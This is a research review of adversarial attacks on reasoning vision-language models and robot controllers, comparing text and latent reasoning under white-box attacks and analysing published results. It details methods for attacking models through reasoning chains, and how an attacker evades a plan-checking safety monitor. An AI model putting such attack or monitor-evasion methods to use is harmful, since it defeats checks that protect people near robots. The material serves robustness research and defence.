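This approach works poorly for long chains. Even if the attack makes every token of a 2,000-token chain 99% likely, the model will write the whole chain only about twice in a billion attempts. However, it would write the first 20 tokens as intended 82% of the time. A sensible attacker would therefore target only a false opening, such as a confident misidentification of the object, and let the model write the rest. Budget forcing would not prevent this, because the attacker knows what text the software inserts and can include it.

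A third option replaces each sampled token with an average of all the candidate tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the whole computation differentiable. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average similarly made the multi-scale ensemble easier to attack. But the model never saw such averages in training, and small errors could build up over thousands of steps, so any image found this way has to be tested on the model with real sampling.

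### Memory for thousands of tokens

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results for every token in every layer. Suppose a language model has 24 layers, and each layer must store 30 vectors of 3,000 entries per token, at two bytes per entry. That comes to about 4.3 megabytes per token, or 17 gigabytes for a chain of 4,000 tokens and 69 gigabytes for a chain of 16,000. The weights of a 20-billion-parameter model take another 40 gigabytes at the same precision, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

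The longest chains would not fit in memory, but gradient checkpointing, a standard technique, solves most of the problem. It stores only one vector per token for each layer and recomputes the others as needed. In this example, it reduces the 69 gigabytes to about 5 and adds roughly one extra forward pass per step. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a white-box PGD attack that uses checkpointing to pass gradients through 12 hidden reasoning steps in a model that controls a robot. Twelve steps is far fewer than thousands of tokens, but when the text of a chain is fixed, the model can process all its tokens in parallel, so a longer chain mainly requires more memory and computation.

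### Attacking both parts of the model

A full test would also need more than one kind of attack, because the encoder and the reasoning can fail separately:

- An encoder-only attack needs no sampling, so it is cheap enough to run for thousands of steps. It should target all the vectors that the language model reads.
- An attack on the answer and the chain uses the gradients described above, with false openings as well as wrong final answers.
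- A combined attack starts from the images that the encoder-only attack produced and continues with the full model.

An image should count as correctly answered only if the model withstands all three. Since sampling makes the answers vary, the evaluator should also draw several chains for each finished image. A model that answers correctly in 70% of its chains is not robust against an attacker who can submit the same image five times.

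To test RICH, the evaluator would run these attacks on the ordinary and the robust InternVL, at short and long reasoning budgets, and optimise new images for each of the four combinations. Reusing images optimised against short reasoning on a model that reasons for longer would again be a transfer attack. Longer reasoning also makes each attack step take more computation, so with a fixed amount of computing time, the attacker gets fewer steps against the long-reasoning model, which could then look more robust only because the attack was weaker.

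### How close later work has come

No published study appears to have run such a test on a reasoning VLM with a robust encoder. In November 2025, the survey *From Perception to Reasoning* described research on attacks and defences for multimodal reasoning models as still at an early stage. Malik and colleagues' white-box tests from June 2026 are much stronger than McDonald and colleagues', but also used LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues studied models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, and exposed them to misleading cues during training, but the cues were in the text prompt, not the image.

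Chen and colleagues came closest in September 2026 with a white-box attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attack biases the model towards a wrong answer before the reasoning starts, so it avoids the sampling problem and needs neither a gradient through the chain nor the memory to compute one. The model had no robust encoder, so the attack's success does not contradict RICH. But the attack would run on the robust InternVL with little modification, using a small fraction of the compute needed to sample thousands of chains. If it succeeded there at every reasoning length, the more elaborate attacks would hardly be necessary.

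## Models that reason in hidden vectors or control robots

Chen and colleagues attacked latent reasoning models, which carry out their intermediate steps in continuous vectors instead of text, and used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a baseline. A second study from 2026 compared robot controllers that reason in text, in vectors or not at all. In both studies, the latent reasoners did worst under white-box attack, though it is doubtful that latent reasoning was the cause in either case.

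### Reasoning without words

A language model that writes text converts its last hidden state, the vector computed by its final layer, into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token and feeds that token's vector back in as the next input. A latent reasoning model skips the conversion for a few steps and feeds back the hidden state itself:

hᵢ = f(x, p, h₁…hᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the image, p is the prompt and hᵢ is the i-th latent vector. After N such steps, the model returns to ordinary text and writes an answer that can depend on x, p and all the latent vectors. According to *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a special token switches the latent mode on, and a typical block has only 6 to 12 vectors. Generating these vectors takes far less computation than writing thousands of tokens, and a vector might hold visual detail that is hard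 to put into words.

Chen and colleagues tested three latent models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Li, Sun and colleagues introduced the first, LVR, in *Latent Visual Reasoning* (2025). They trained it on images with a box around the region relevant to the question, and penalised the squared distance between its latent vectors and the encoder's vectors for that region. *Monet* (2025) compresses cues from auxiliary images, such as crops, into its latent vectors. SkiLa, from *Sketch-in-Latents* (2025), alternates between written thoughts and latent "sketches".

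Latent reasoning also spares a white-box attacker the sampling problem, because gradients pass exactly through steps that involve no choice of token.

### Accuracy under noise and under attack

Chen and colleagues ran the same attack on all four models, for up to 50 PGD steps at 4/255. For comparison, they moved every pixel value up or down by 4/255 at random. They repeated this 50 times and counted a question only if the model answered it correctly every time. The samples had 100 questions from V*, 150 from MMVP and 100 from MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about images.

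| Dataset | Model | Clean (%) | Random noise, all 50 draws (%) | White-box attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (text) | 42.00 | 29.00 | 8.67 |
| V* | LVR | 72.00 | 64.00 | 0.33 |
| V* | Monet | 70.00 | 61.00 | 3.33 |
| V* | SkiLa | 73.00 | 64.00 | 6.33 |
| MMVP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (text) | 72.67 | 54.00 | 10.89 |
| MMVP | LVR | 70.67 | 58.67 | 3.33 |
| MMVP | Monet | 68.67 | 60.00 | 3.78 |
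| MMVP | SkiLa | 68.67 | 47.33 | 1.78 |
| MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (text) | 56.00 | 30.00 | 18.33 |
| MMStar | LVR | 62.00 | 53.00 | 11.33 |
| MMStar | Monet | 59.00 | 51.00 | 8.67 |
| MMStar | SkiLa | 55.00 | 35.00 | 5.00 |

The V* comparison looks the most dramatic but is the least trustworthy, because the text model's clean score is unusually low. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, measured 79.6% for the same base model on V*, about level with the three latent models. Chen and colleagues halved the width and height of the V* images to save memory, but their latent models scored only 5 to 9 points lower than in Park and colleagues' tests, while the base model scored 38 points lower. Guessing would score about 35%, so their text baseline could hardly do the task even without an attack.

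MMVP is a fairer test. Before the attack, all four models score within four points of one another, and the base model's 72.67% is close to the 70.3% that Park and colleagues report. Under attack, the text model still answered about 16 of the 150 questions correctly, and the latent models between 3 and 6. The difference is probably real, but all the models had nearly collapsed. With more than 50 attack steps, they might all have reached zero, so the gap may show only how quickly the attack works on each.

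Testing with random noise would have nearly reversed the ranking. On MMStar, the text model kept 30 of its 56 points through all 50 draws of noise, while LVR kept 53 of 62. This may be because a long written answer has more places where a slight change can alter the rest of the text.

How well attacks transferred between models depended on the benchmark. On MMVP questions that all three latent models could answer, Monet stayed correct on 96% to 97% when the images came from attacks on LVR or SkiLa, but on only 5% when the attack targeted Monet itself. On V*, images from attacks on either of the other two models reduced Monet's accuracy to less than 2%. The V* images have about 17 times as many pixels, which may explain why the attacks transferred better there. Chen and colleagues also ran a query attack on LVR, but it lowered MMVP accuracy only to 49.33% after 300 queries.

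### The vectors hardly change, and hardly matter

SkiLa's latent vectors barely changed under attack, though they should change if the attack worked by corrupting the latent reasoning. The vectors for a clean MMVP image and its attacked version had an average cosine similarity of 0.978. Vectors for entirely different questions had a similarity of 0.980, so they contained little about the question in the first place, and their similarity under attack isn't evidence of stability.

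Chen and colleagues then swapped the reasoning between clean and attacked images, or replaced the latent vectors with zeros. The table shows accuracy on MMVP.

| Image and reasoning used | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | LVR (%) | Monet (%) | SkiLa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, its own reasoning | 72.67 | 70.67 | 68.67 | 68.67 |
| Clean image, reasoning from attacked image | 31.33 | 70.00 | 68.67 | 68.67 |
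| Clean image, zeros | – | 68.67 | 60.66 | 68.00 |
| Attacked image, its own reasoning | 9.33 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Attacked image, reasoning from clean image | 40.00 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Attacked image, zeros | – | 4.67 | 10.00 | 4.00 |

Giving the text model reasoning from a clean image raised its accuracy on attacked images from 9.33% to 40%. Part of that gain may be trivial, since written reasoning often states the answer before the model gives it. Changing the hidden vectors in LVR and SkiLa had almost no effect. On V*, LVR scored 72% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones regardless of which vectors it received, even all zeros.

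Monet lost eight points when zeros replaced its vectors, but the vectors may not have held useful information. Viveiros and colleagues tested an earlier training stage of Monet on the dataset that supplied much of its training material. Zeros cut its accuracy from 76% to 41%, yet it scored 78% when they skipped the latent steps altogether, so the zeros themselves seem to have disrupted the model.

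The same group tested LVR, Monet and two other latent models on V* and on BLINK, a perception benchmark. In every case, at least one meaningless replacement kept accuracy within two points of normal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Monet the same fixed vector at every latent step for every question, and its V* accuracy rose by half a point (*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*).

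Viveiros and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. The latent vectors usually encode a crop of a picture that the model already receives in full, so it can answer without them. When the researchers trained a model on pictures with the relevant region hidden, it came to depend on the vectors, scoring 75% with correct vectors and about 60% with meaningless ones.

### What the attack tested

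The experiment therefore provides little evidence about latent visual reasoning itself. The attack changes which answer the model favours just before the latent steps begin, and those steps then have almost no effect on the answer. In effect, Chen and colleagues compared three models that answer directly with one that writes out its reasoning first. On this reading, the result agrees with the 2024 attacks on written reasoning, where chain of thought also gave some protection.

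Even this reading somewhat favours the text model, because the same loss attacks its answer less directly. In a latent model the attacked position comes shortly before the answer, while the text model writes a whole chain in between. An attacker who also optimised the opening of the written chain might close the gap. Attacking Qwen2.5-VL-7B while it answered directly would have been a useful control. If its performance had fallen as far as LVR's, latent reasoning could hardly be the cause of LVR's result.

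Latent reasoning is not necessarily safer when it influences the answer. Chen and colleagues also attacked text-only models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by adding five optimised tokens before the question. Accuracy fell from 56% to 3.89% for CODI, a latent model, but only from 40.67% to 25.33% for the Llama model on which CODI is based. The attack also worked through CODI's latent vectors, since accuracy dropped to 33% when the model received a clean problem together with vectors from an attacked one.

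Park and colleagues designed a VLM, CVRR, to depend on its latent steps. It runs the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B normally, then passes the question's hidden states repeatedly through one layer, which uses the same image vectors each time. Before answering, it deletes the image vectors and everything else computed from the image except the final latent state, which is then the answer's only source of visual information. Under this restriction, CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, while LVR, Monet and SkiLa scored 36% to 39%, which is close to guessing.

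Nobody appears to have attacked CVRR, although doing so would be a much better test of whether latent reasoning can resist an altered image. CVRR would probably offer little resistance, because each repetition uses the same corrupted image vectors and the attacker can compute exact gradients through every repetition.

Developers should run the replacement test first. If replacing the latent vectors with zeros or with vectors from another image leaves the answers unchanged, the latent steps cannot be protecting the model. A monitor that checks those vectors for signs of an attack would also have little to detect.

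### Robot controllers with and without reasoning

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, usually as seven numbers per time step that specify how the arm and gripper move. An attacked VLM gives one wrong answer, but a VLA keeps acting on new camera images, so an early mistake changes every later image.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Tuan Duong Trinh, Naveed Akhtar and Basim Azam) compares three vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting an object in a basket. OpenVLA-OFT maps images directly to movements. DeepThinkVLA writes a short plan before it acts. RD-VLA passes its hidden state through the same block of layers 12 times before it acts.

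They introduced disturbances at three points in the sequence from perception to action:

- At the vision stage, they altered the camera image with random noise, with a single gradient step (FGSM) or with ten PGD steps.
- At the reasoning stage, they replaced the object named in DeepThinkVLA's plan with a different one. The other two models write no plan to alter.
- At the action stage, they added random noise to the movement commands.

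The PGD attacker had access to the weights of all three models. The FGSM images used against RD-VLA were generated on DeepThinkVLA and transferred, and the random noise required no knowledge of any model. Each figure below is the share of tasks completed in 600 simulated episodes.

| Model | Parameters | Clean (%) | Image noise (%) | FGSM, 8/255 (%) | PGD, 4/255 (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
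| OpenVLA-OFT, no reasoning | 7 billion | 96.5 | 89.0 | 83.5 | 35.2 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA, text | 3 billion | 93.0 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 75.5 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA, latent | 0.5 billion | 89.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 (transferred) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The noise was strong, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the pixel range. The two larger models tolerated it, but RD-VLA did not. Under PGD at 8/255, the model that writes a plan completed far more tasks than the model without reasoning, and RD-VLA completed none.

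### Whether the written plan helped

The experiments give little evidence that DeepThinkVLA's lead comes from its plan. When Trinh and colleagues switched the plan off and repeated the noise test, success fell from 92.7% to 91.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not repeat the PGD attack without the plan, though an effect would matter most there. The actions also depend only loosely on the plan. When the plan named the wrong object, the robot still completed 87% of its tasks.

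The PGD score for DeepThinkVLA may be too high. At 4/255, the model's success rate was 75.5% under ten PGD steps but 75.0% under a single FGSM step, and Athalye and colleagues list a single-step attack outperforming an iterative one as a warning sign of gradient masking. For FGSM, the researchers generated the plan from the clean image and held it fixed while computing the perturbation, then let the model write a new plan for the attacked image. If they did the same for PGD, the attack never optimised its effect on the plan, which could have inflated the score. They checked OpenVLA-OFT for gradient masking but report no such check for DeepThinkVLA.

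The attack on RD-VLA did not have this limitation, because its gradients passed through all 12 repetitions. This makes the comparison between written and latent reasoning uneven, and the models also differ in size, training data and how they output movements. Because they tested only one model of each kind, Trinh and colleagues treat their findings as applying to these models, not to types of reasoning.

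### More repetitions did not help RD-VLA

RD-VLA offers a direct test of extra inference-time compute, because the number of repetitions K can change without retraining. Trinh and colleagues ran it with K = 4, 8 and 12 under PGD at 8/255, and it completed no tasks at any setting. They also measured how strongly the attack was amplified:

ρ(K) = average change in the action / ε

ρ stayed at about 49 between K = 8 and K = 12. It would have doubled if every repetition had multiplied the disturbance by the same factor, which they estimated at about 1.19. They conclude that the fragility is built into the architecture and does not accumulate with depth.

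The result clearly shows that more computation brought no protection. The conclusion about accumulation is weaker, because the attack had already done as much damage as it could. The average change in the action was 1.51 at 4/255 and 1.54 at 8/255, so halving the budget nearly doubled ρ, which should not happen with a true amplification factor. With the change in the action at its ceiling, ρ could not rise with K either. The comparison needs a budget small enough that RD-VLA still completes some of its tasks.

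### Reading the plan as a warning signal

A written plan may also be useful because software can check it. Trinh and colleagues built a monitor that compares the plan with the instruction. It detected swapped objects with an AUC of 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An attacker who put the correct object's name back into the corrupted plan reduced this to 0.493. The monitor was also near chance against FGSM images at 8/255, with an AUC of 0.551.

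They then combined the plan check with a check for unusual movements and stopped the robot whenever the combined score was too high. Under PGD, task success fell from 49.8% without the monitor to 42.2% with it. The researchers present this as a ceiling on such defences, but they counted every stop as a failure, so no monitor could have raised the success rate.

The monitor stopped 27.7% of attacked episodes. The paper's figures imply that 7.7 points of these would have succeeded and the other 20 would have failed, so the monitor caught about 40% of all failures. For a robot near people, stopping may be much better than a wrong movement, and a false alarm rate of 8.5% on clean episodes might be tolerable. The monitor would protect less against an attacker who knows about it. When the attack was also designed to keep the movements looking normal, the monitor's AUC on one group of tasks fell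 from 0.895 to 0.669.

### Robust encoders for robots

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Trinh and colleagues defended a model with an adversarially trained encoder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for robot-control models in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, but none of their models reasons before acting. They tested against patches, which visibly change one area of the image, so their results are not comparable with those for perturbations limited to 8/255.

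Fine-tuning the encoder on attacked images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on long tasks from 10.0% to 85.2% against patches made for the undefended model, but the rate was only 43.8% against patches optimised for the defended model. Protection also depended on the kind of patch. In the related model OpenVLA, training the encoder against one patch attack gave a success rate of 60.4% under that attack and 2.8% under another. A different training method gave success rates of 74.6% and 73.0% under the same two attacks.

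Zhang and colleagues also found that robustness can be transferred between tasks. For each of two tasks, they calculated how adversarial training changed an encoder's weights. They then averaged these changes, rescaled the result and added it to the encoder of a robot trained for a third task. On a physical robot arm with printed patches, average task success was 20.3% without a defence, 45.8% with the transferred weight changes and 48.5% with adversarial training on the task itself. The undefended robot's success rate was 68% without a patch.

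If the copied weights work in a VLA that writes plans, researchers could test the two defences together without adversarial training for every task. The robust InternVL still lacks a white-box test. Researchers could run the same test on DeepThinkVLA with a robust encoder, with its plan switched on or off, and on CVRR with different numbers of latent repetitions.
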